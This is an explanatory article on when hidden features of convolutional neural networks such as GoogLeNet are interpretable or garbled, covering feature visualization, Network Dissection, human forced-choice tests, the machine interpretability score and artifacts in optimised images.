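# When hidden features of convolutional neural networks are interpretable and when they are garbled

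## What are hidden features, and what does it mean for one to be interpretable or garbled?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes pixels through a series of layers to produce an output such as a class label. The input and output numbers have obvious meanings, since each input is the brightness of a pixel in red, green or blue, and each output is the score of a named class. The layers in between, called hidden layers, also represent properties of the image. These properties are the network's hidden features, and nobody chooses them. Designers set the number and size of the layers, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels. Researchers find that some of the resulting features are easy to name, such as a wheel or a dog's snout, while others show nothing they recognise. Since the mid-2010s, they have been trying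 to explain why the same training process produces both.

### From pixels to activations

Such a network processes an image with filters, small blocks of weights that it applies to one patch of the image after another. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* describe the filters in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each filter in its first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. At each placement, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The filter then moves four pixels. An image 227 pixels wide fits 55 placements in each direction, so one filter produces a 55-by-55 grid of numbers, called its activation map.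 The layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 maps.

A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one corner of a photograph is worth detecting in the others. Sharing weights reduces the number of adjustable values in the layer from about 106 million to about 35,000. It also lets us ask what a filter responds to without asking where. The output of one filter across the whole image is called a channel, and here "unit" means one channel. Many researchers say "neuron" instead, sometimes for the whole channel and sometimes for its value at a single position.

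After the sum comes the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The activation of unit k at position (x, y) is then

aₖ(x, y) = max(0, wₖ · p(x, y) + bₖ)

where p(x, y) lists the inputs under the filter at that position, wₖ lists the filter's weights and bₖ is its bias. In later layers the inputs are the activation maps of the layer before, and each filter extends through all of them. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* has a very small example, a filter one pixel wide with weight +1 on red and −1 on green. Before the ReLU its output is positive in red regions, negative in green ones and zero on grey of any brightness, so it measures something that neither colour channel measures alone. Pooling steps between some of the layers shrink the maps, and each position in a deep layer depends on a larger piece of the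 image than a position in an early one. In this way edges can combine into textures and curves, and those into parts of objects.

A deep layer may have several hundred units. Layer 4c of GoogLeNet, the network in which much of this research began, has 512, each with an activation at every position on a 14-by-14 grid. The 512 activations at a position, a₁ to a₅₁₂, form a vector, and the layer's state consists of the vectors at all 196 positions. A feature need not belong to one unit. For any list of weights v₁ to v₅₁₂, the sum v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₅₁₂a₅₁₂ gives the layer's activity along a direction, and a single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The next layer's filters compute such sums, so they can use a combination of units as easily as one unit. Single units do seem somewhat easier for people to interpret. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature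 Visualization* that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single units.

### Two ways of looking at a unit

The simpler method needs only a dataset. Researchers run many images through the network, record how strongly the unit fires on each, and look at those with the highest values, called the top-activating images. These are real photographs, and researchers can also look further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately. But objects often appear together in photographs. In an example from the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, if every top image contains a dog and a tennis ball, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or the combination.

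Feature visualization creates an image instead. Starting from random noise, a program computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation and changes the pixels step by step to raise it, under constraints that suppress noise. What appears in the image is there because it excites the unit, not because it merely accompanies something that does. But a single image shows only one extreme case. The image for unit 143 of GoogLeNet's layer 4a looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated a deliberately varied set of images for the unit, some had no eyes, but all had fur texture. This broadly matched the dataset, where the images that excited the unit included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

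A unit or direction is interpretable if people can identify the pattern it responds to and predict its response to new images. It is garbled if they find no single pattern. Both terms describe how well people can understand a unit or direction, so a garbled unit is not necessarily defective.

The curve detectors in GoogLeNet's layer 3b, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined in *Zoom In*, show how far the demand for prediction can be taken. Each unit responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. When the researchers drew artificial curves, the units fired only near the expected orientation, and they did not fire strongly on straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its activation gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation began to fire. They also set the weights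 of a replacement detector by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledge that these tests do not exclude a rare second trigger, and the follow-up article *Curve Detectors* also concluded that any such trigger would have to be rare.

*Zoom In* reports that researchers in 2020 disagreed about whether units like these are typical. Many took meaningful units almost for granted, while many others thought that networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns people cannot perceive, and that the famous examples were misreadings. Drawing on thousands of hours of studying individual units, the paper argues that the typical unit (or, in some cases, some other direction) can be understood, though not always easily.

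### One network, from wheels to collages

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, for that year's ImageNet contest. The network has 22 layers with weights. Most of them are in nine modules, labelled 3a to 5b, each of which runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs into one block of channels. The nine blocks contain 5,488 units in total. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows the units of all nine, with brief comments on each block. These comments, combined with the block sizes published in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, give a rough map of the network.

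| Layer | Grid | Units | What the units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | Simple local textures |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | More complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | Bookshelves, dog eyes, text and rivets |
| 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | Billiard balls, architecture, trees against the sky |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | Wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | Dog snouts, snake heads; the first mixtures of unrelated things |
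| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | Particular animal species, cat fur; more mixtures |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights, in pictures that are harder to read |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | Mostly nothing that people can name |

The nameable detectors are in the middle of the network. The appendix recommends starting with 4c, which has many wheel detectors and units that respond to dogs only when they are on a leash. By 4e, the labels begin to fail. One unit responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. According to the appendix, the things combined in this layer usually look alike. "A wide dish with something standing up in the middle" describes both the antenna and the hat, so the sombrero unit may detect one consistent feature that cuts across human categories.

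By contrast, the appendix calls layer 5b's pictures "mostly nonsensical collages" and adds that the layer's units no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. A viewer can still identify specific subjects in some of the pictures, but usually only with the help of varied visualizations and top-activating images. This seems odd, because only one averaging step and one weighted sum separate layer 5b from the scores for named classes.

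GoogLeNet nevertheless had a reputation for having interpretable neurons. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for their demonstrations in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful". They did not know why, but they were investigating and hoped the answer would yield principles for designing interpretable models. They based the remark on their experience of examining the units and gave no figures for other networks. They also reported that many GoogLeNet units had less clear meanings, including "poly-semantic" units that respond to a mixture such as cats and cars. We therefore need to explain both why some networks have more nameable units than others and why units differ so much within a single network, even though they were trained together.

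### Four kinds of apparent garbling

Part of the difficulty is that people apply the word "garbled", or some equivalent, to at least four different situations.

A unit can look garbled because of how its picture was made. If a program maximises the unit's activation with no constraint on the image, the result fills with high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but never occurs in photographs. *Feature Visualization* shows this happening and attributes it partly to pooling and to filters that skip pixels as they move. If the optimisation runs long enough, what the unit detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates. Improving the method changes the picture, not the unit. Layer 5a may be a milder case, since its pictures are hard to read but the concepts behind them are, according to the appendix, often still quite specific.

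A unit may also mix several features. The standard example is unit 55 of layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues conclude that these are separate features, without a hidden resemblance like the one in the sombrero example, because the synthetic images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things. They call such units polysemantic and attribute them to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A unit can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. For example, another GoogLeNet unit responds to dog heads seen from any side, which are different appearances of one thing. Polysemantic units make the connections between units hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections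 that nobody can consider separately.

Other features are consistent but have no name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water, a familiar sight that no ordinary word describes. In a better-studied example, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. The images that activate them most look like a random assortment: the lattice of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird, the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. All of them contain a change from fine detail to smoothness, often because a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Artificial images with the same contrast also activate the units, which later layers use largely to find the boundaries of objects. The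 researchers had not expected such a feature, and it confused them at first. It is still interpretable by the definition above, once somebody has worked out the description.

The remaining possibility is a narrow shortcut, a pattern that works on the training images and hardly anywhere else. *Understanding RL Vision* reports on networks that learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past obstacles to reach a coin. One version trained on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects, apparently because it had memorised how long each level had left to run. In two training runs, this version completed more than 99.9% of its training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes something similar in a network trained on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog.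 Heat maps of the influential pixels highlighted the on-screen timer and the clouds, which both change as the character advances. A timer is easy to name, but an observer who expects the network to respond to the terrain would be unlikely to think of it.

These situations can also occur together. In a CoinRun network trained on endlessly varied levels, the researchers found directions in an intermediate layer whose top-activating image patches plainly showed coins, buzzsaws and the edges of boxes. Feature visualization of the same layer produced only featureless clouds of colour, whatever adjustments they tried. They attribute this to shortcuts that the game still permits, based on small groups of pixels, which work well on the game's own images but behave unpredictably on the much wider range of images that the optimisation explores. If that is right, the same layer had a nameable feature,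 a bad picture and a shortcut. The cause of an unreadable image can't be determined from the image alone, so the experiments in the following sections change the picture, the set of directions, the architecture or the training to try to identify it.

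## How is the interpretability of a feature measured?

Since 2017, researchers have tried to quantify interpretability, because looking at pictures of a few units cannot show whether people have identified the right pattern or can predict how a unit will respond to new images. Some compare a unit's activity with existing human labels for the images. Others show people images that strongly activate the unit, then test how well those people understand what it responds to.

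### Comparing units with labelled images

In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit as if it were a program for finding one kind of thing in photographs, and scored how well it did the job. For this they needed images in which people had marked where things are. They merged several existing collections into one dataset, Broden, whose labels cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, although scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The longer journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, gives a total of 1,197 concepts. (The counts for the six categories add up to 1,376, possibly because some words appear in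 more than one category.)

The researchers run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's activation map each time. They then find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally high activations have no advantage over units with low ones. Next they enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation, and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask. For unit k and concept c, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

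IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, i) ∩ L(c, i)| / Σ |M(k, i) ∪ L(c, i)|

Here M(k, i) is unit k's mask on image i, L(c, i) is the set of pixels in image i labelled with concept c, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the same category as c.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 100,000 pixels in the images with labelled parts, 60,000 pixels in those images have the label "wheel", and 20,000 pixels are in both sets. The union is 100,000 + 60,000 − 20,000 = 140,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 140,000, or about 0.14. If only 5,000 pixels overlapped, the union would be 155,000 pixels and the IoU about 0.03. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, so the unit would be a wheel detector in the first case but not the second. If a unit is above the threshold for several concepts, they keep the one with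 the highest IoU.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable. The cut-off is harder to reach for common concepts. A mask that covers 0.5% of the dataset cannot score 0.04 on a concept that covers more than 12.5% of it, even if the whole mask lies within the concept. This matters most for colours, because every pixel has one of only eleven colour names. A flawless detector for a colour that covered 9% of the pixels would score about 0.056, only slightly above the cut-off.

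The researchers score a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts for which the layer has at least one detector. Forty dog detectors therefore add only one to the count. Zhou and colleagues also divide the count by the number of units in the layer, but they prefer the plain count because it better reflects the variety of concepts. Most published rankings of architectures by Network Dissection use the plain count.

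To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to rate descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In an earlier study, people had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and written a short description of the unit. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable if a new group of raters agreed with its description. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw 15 images with the most activating regions highlighted and answered yes or no when asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection, but the raters did not know which.

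| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Human phrases rated as descriptive | Network Dissection labels rated as descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels come closest to human descriptions in the last convolutional layer. In the first layer, Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the units that people could describe. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. Network Dissection labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines". The person's phrase probably better predicts how the unit would respond to a picture of window blinds.

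This check measures how often the label is right for units that people had already managed to describe, so it doesn't show how often Network Dissection gives a confident label to a unit that people find garbled.

The method also misses interpretable units, because a unit that responds to something without a label in Broden counts as detecting nothing, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The curve detectors in GoogLeNet's layer 3b are among the best-understood units in any network, but a list of English words for objects, materials and textures is unlikely to include "curve with a radius of 60 pixels at this orientation". A low count of unique detectors can therefore mean either that a layer is garbled or that its features are missing from the list.

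### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Testing how well people predict a feature's activations measures its interpretability without a list of concepts. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants two new photographs and asked which activated a given GoogLeNet unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. To help them decide, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activated the unit, and the other showed nine that activated it least. Strong activation meant a high average over the unit's whole activation map. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and learned after each answer whether they were right.

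The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic feature visualizations, and close to 50% with no references. Because participants never had to say what the unit detected, the test is suitable for features that have no name, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the participant has identified the pattern.

Some of the results suggest that the test is rather easy. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay participants. Participants scored only slightly higher on units the researchers had picked because they looked interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Borowski and colleagues conclude that the hand-picked examples in publications are not badly unrepresentative. Alternatively, scores above 90% may leave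 too little room for a difference to show. The researchers wrote that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and did not know how the participants had done it. Three participants said that the images that activated a unit least had been important to their decisions.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the laboratory test as a large online experiment. They recruited more than 1,900 people to judge 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. Participants first had to pass practice trials, and the researchers included obvious questions in the main experiment to catch inattentive participants. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all quality checks. A unit's score is the proportion of correct answers. With photographs as references, the networks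 averaged around 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant.

Those scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the query images are among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. For two networks, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images from the web, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme query images, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations, and kept the same reference images. Even an image at the 99th percentile is far from the most activating, since roughly 12,800 of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training images activate the unit more strongly.

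Performance fell sharply even at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers did not try these references on the harder queries because scores with them had been fairly low even in the easy version. A high score on the easy test did not reliably mean a small drop on the harder ones, so the easy test did not identify the units that people understood most thoroughly. These results are a serious problem for the claim that people can predict what a unit will do. In the easy test, people can usually tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least, but they know much less about how it responds to the images in between.

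The drop may occur because moderate activations have a different cause from extreme ones, so the references show participants the wrong pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak with a smooth tail, which they take as a sign that the harder queries belong to the same regime as the easy ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two patterns with overlapping activations can also produce one smooth peak. For example, a unit might respond strongly to cat faces and moderately to car fronts, with no dip in the distribution between them. The drop may therefore reflect both the limits of people's understanding and some units' responses to more than one pattern.

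### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the forced-choice test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that scores how similar two images are and was tuned to match human judgements. Computing the resulting machine interpretability score (MIS) for an average network takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

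Let E₊ be the nine strongly activating reference images and E₋ the nine weakly activating ones, and let q₊ and q₋ be the strongly and weakly activating query images. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query and the images in a reference set. For each query, the program computes how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

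The choice is correct if Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋. To get a graded score, the researchers turn the difference into a probability:

p = σ(α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The MIS of a unit is the average of p over 20 tasks with different images. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises as the difference grows. The researchers fitted it to the human scores for 5% of the tested units and report a value of 0.16. The printed formula multiplies the difference by α, but 0.16 can't be right as a multiplier. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ is never more than 4. Multiplying by 0.16 would give a probability of at most σ(0.64), or about 0.65, but the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some groups of units. Those scores are possible if 0.16 is a divisor, which is the same as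 multiplying by 6.25.

Suppose, on that reading, that the strong query has an average similarity of 0.55 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the weak query has 0.32 and 0.37. Then Δ₊ is 0.25, Δ₋ is −0.05 and the difference is 0.30. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.875, and the probability of a correct choice is about 0.87. Multiplying by 0.16 instead would give a probability of 0.51, close to chance.

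The MIS matches the human scores well, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. The human scores are noisy because each comes from only about 30 answers, and a simulation of this noise put the highest achievable correlation at about 0.82. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, also sorted the units by MIS into 20 groups of equal size and found a correlation of 0.99 between the groups' MIS and their average human scores.

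The correlation is 0.98 for averages over whole networks, but this is a weak test of whether the score works for a particular unit. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with either of two older similarity measures, the correlation for networks stayed just as high, while for single units it fell to about 0.5 with one and 0.7 with the other.

A better test is to predict how people will do before collecting their answers. From the GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 units that nobody had tested, Zimmermann and colleagues selected the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The high group's MIS averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group's averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 people took the forced-choice test on these units. In both networks, they did best on the high group, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the low group. The correlation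 between human and machine scores on the new data was 0.85.

The MIS can therefore replace the human participants in this test, but it has the same flaws as the test. The researchers warn that training networks to maximise the score might produce networks that score well but are no easier to interpret.

### Getting the right answer by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) identified a flaw in the forced-choice test that the earlier participants had hinted at in their remarks. A participant can choose the correct query without any idea of what the unit detects. If several of the least activating references show corn, and one of the two queries does too, the participant can pick the other query knowing only that corn doesn't strongly activate the unit.

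To find out how much this matters, the researchers ranked 50,000 images by how strongly each activated the unit. They then replaced the strongly activating references with images from around rank 25,000, which carry little or no information about what the unit detects, and kept the least activating references. If the test measured only people's understanding of what activates a unit, participants should now have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. For this network, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%).

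Elimination therefore helps, and it helps more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline, because ResNet-50 is 23 percentage points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 above its own.

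The reversal depends on how we correct for the baseline. Subtracting it makes no allowance for a network with a higher baseline having less room to improve. If we instead divide each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100%, both networks score about 57%. Either way, we can't tell from the original three-point lead which network people understand better, and small differences in raw scores between other networks are equally doubtful until someone measures their baselines.

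The MIS has the same weakness, as we can see by rearranging its formula:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The first bracket compares the two queries with the images that strongly activate the unit, and the second compares them with the images that weakly activate it. If the strongly activating images have nothing in common, the first bracket will be near zero, but the second can still be large when the weakly activating images look alike. Close agreement with human scores doesn't rule out this problem, since people could also rely on the weakly activating images.

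The objection is weaker against comparisons within one network, such as the fall in performance on harder queries, because participants had the same weakly activating references in every version of that test. But the control experiment gives only an average for each network, and elimination may well help more with some units than with others.

### Asking where a feature fires and what it is

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. In both, participants see a synthetic image of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it fires in each photograph. Neither task includes weakly activating images, so participants can't answer by elimination.

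In the localizability task, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is. The researchers compare the click with a heatmap of the new photograph, which they compute with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

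0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. For a feature that fires in one small spot, m, the fraction of pixels cooler than average, might be 0.8. A click at the 95th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15 / 0.20, or about 0.88. For a feature that fires over a wide area, with m at 0.55, a click at the same percentile scores 0.94.

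The researchers adjusted the scores this way to put every feature on a common scale with chance at 0.5, but the adjustment is imperfect. Somebody who clicked at random would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.5 only when m is 0.5. For the small feature above, random clicks would average 0.35. A score of 0.5 is therefore harder to reach for features that fire in small spots than for those that fire over wide areas. Participants may also click on the most prominent object out of habit, which would raise their scores whenever the feature fires there. The heatmap is also an estimate, but the broad order of the networks stayed the same when the researchers scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method.

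In the semanticity task, participants describe the feature in a short phrase and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. To measure plausibility, the researchers crop the most strongly activating region of each of the nine photographs and use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well the description fits these crops. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. To measure agreement, the researchers use a language model that compares sentences to score how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The confidence ratings help to distinguish features that are ambiguous to people, who disagree and are unsure, from features that people have probably misread, because they are sure but their descriptions fit the images badly.

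The researchers used these tasks on six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Localizability and plausibility ranked the networks similarly, with a correlation of 0.84. This is encouraging because the two tasks are so different, but it is based on only six networks. Confidence was a poor guide, since the network whose features people described most confidently came last on localizability. The features tested were directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single units. Published comparisons of units in convolutional networks still rely mostly on Network Dissection, the forced-choice test and the MIS.

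### What the measures do with each kind of garbling

A low score is not enough to determine why a feature looks garbled, and the four situations described earlier affect the measures differently. A badly made picture has no effect on Network Dissection, which uses only activations on labelled photographs. It can lower scores on the forced-choice test and the MIS, but only if the references are synthetic. In the first forced-choice experiment, the network stayed the same, so the gap between 92% and 82% came from the change of pictures. Participants in the localizability and semanticity tasks also see a synthetic picture, but they can rely on the photographs and heatmaps instead.

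Mixed features are more troublesome, because a unit that responds to two unrelated things can still score well. Network Dissection records only the best label. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is a unit in GoogLeNet's layer 4e that fires on both jets and white ellipsoids. In the forced-choice test, a person who sees cats and cars among the references can correctly match a cat query to the cats without noticing that the unit is mixed. The MIS should penalise mixtures somewhat more, since it averages the similarity over all nine references and a cat does not look much like a car. Agreement between descriptions should fall if some people write "cats" and others write "cars", but not if everybody writes "cats and cars".

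Features that have no name fail in Network Dissection because it has no label for them. They are likely to score badly on semanticity too, because people must describe them in words and CLIP must match those words to the images. The forced-choice test and localizability suit such features better, because people can recognise or point to something they can't name. The MIS depends on whether DreamSim detects the resemblance between the images that activate a feature. It might miss this for the high-low frequency detectors, whose top-activating images look very different from one another.

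The measures test whether people can recognise a pattern or whether it matches a label, but none is designed to detect a narrow shortcut, a pattern that stops being useful outside the training images. A unit that detected the on-screen timer in Sonic the Hedgehog would probably do very well on the forced-choice test, localizability and semanticity, because people can easily spot, point to and name a timer.

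## When is the picture at fault and not the feature?

A unit can look garbled because the search that made its picture went wrong. Feature visualization optimises an image to activate the unit strongly, but many images that do so don't show what the unit detects in photographs. Researchers have added constraints that make the pictures easier to read, but each constraint can also remove something the unit detects or add something unrelated to it.

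### Why the plain search produces noise

Let f(x) be a unit's activation on image x, averaged over its activation map. The aim is to find

x* = argmax f(x)

The usual method is gradient ascent, the step-by-step adjustment of pixels described earlier, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out as follows:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∂f/∂x gives the effect of each pixel on f. The search stops at a local maximum, an image for which no small change increases f, and there may be very many such images.

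Without constraints, this produces the fine, speckled high-frequency noise described earlier. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the problem to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time, because both put a pattern into the gradient. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7 and so on, so pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and pixel 4 only once. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from each placement that covers it, so it tends to be larger at every second pixel. In two dimensions this creates a checkerboard, which accumulates in the image over thousands of steps.

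The formula also does nothing to keep x close to a photograph. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and training never corrected the unit's response to images in which they don't. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues observed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than natural images do. The search therefore ends outside the unit's normal operating range.

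### What each remedy hides or adds

One remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) for unnatural images:

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

The penalty may be the total difference between neighbouring pixels, with λ setting its weight. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress speckle, but also real edges and fine textures, so the picture for a unit that detects fine texture may be misleadingly smooth. A filter that avoids blurring across edges reduces the damage slightly.

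Another remedy is to shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that the search maximises the average activation over many such changes. The GoogLeNet pictures in *Feature Visualization* were made with shifts of up to 16 pixels, a second shift of up to 8, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. These changes suppress speckle because it depends on the exact alignment of pixels and filters. They also suppress any other pattern that depends on exact alignment, even if the unit responds to it in real images.

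The same pictures also relied on a change of coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each wave. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The researchers adjusted waves instead of pixels, rescaled them so that all frequencies had equal energy, and made a similar correction for colours. Fine detail then builds up more slowly. The maxima of f stay where they were, but the search may reach a different one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. It seems to reduce speckle even without other remedies.

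The most realistic pictures come from learned priors, which are models trained to generate natural images. The search is limited to images the generator can produce. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, adjusts a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion until the resulting image strongly activates the chosen units. It is hard to tell which parts of the image come from the unit and which from the generator. If a unit detects only fur, a generator that has learned to draw whole animals may still draw a whole dog. A text prompt also limits what the picture can show, probably most for features that have no name.

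A learned prior can also hide a feature completely. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualized features of a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image over many steps. One feature's activity peaked three times during this process. Pictures for two of the peaks clearly showed a human figure, as did the feature's dataset examples. Pictures for the third peak were plain images resembling the prior, and anyone who saw only those would have thought the feature meaningless.

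### Why pictures from different networks are hard to compare

Researchers chose most of these settings by looking at pictures from GoogLeNet. While preparing their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the settings did not transfer well. The best values depended on the network and on the unit's place in it, and could differ even between two units in the same layer. A network could therefore look less interpretable only because its pictures were made with the wrong settings.

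They adjusted the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit. The program took at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient, averaged over a long window, was no longer shrinking. The diversity term pushes several pictures of the same unit to differ from one another. If its weight is too low, the pictures may all show the same thing, and if it is too high, they may activate the unit only weakly or contain unrelated details such as eyes. The program looked for the largest weight at which the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as any image in the dataset. It multiplied the weight by ten until the pictures fell below that level, then narrowed the range in six more steps.

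This matched the networks on how strongly the pictures activated their units, but not necessarily on how readable the pictures were. The researchers did not retune the other choices, and they left vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because they found no method they trusted.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to think the remaining differences matter. The researchers used the Fourier method on a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then compared the average strength of each frequency with that in real ImageNet photographs. The synthetic pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they report that no number of random transformations solves it on modern networks.

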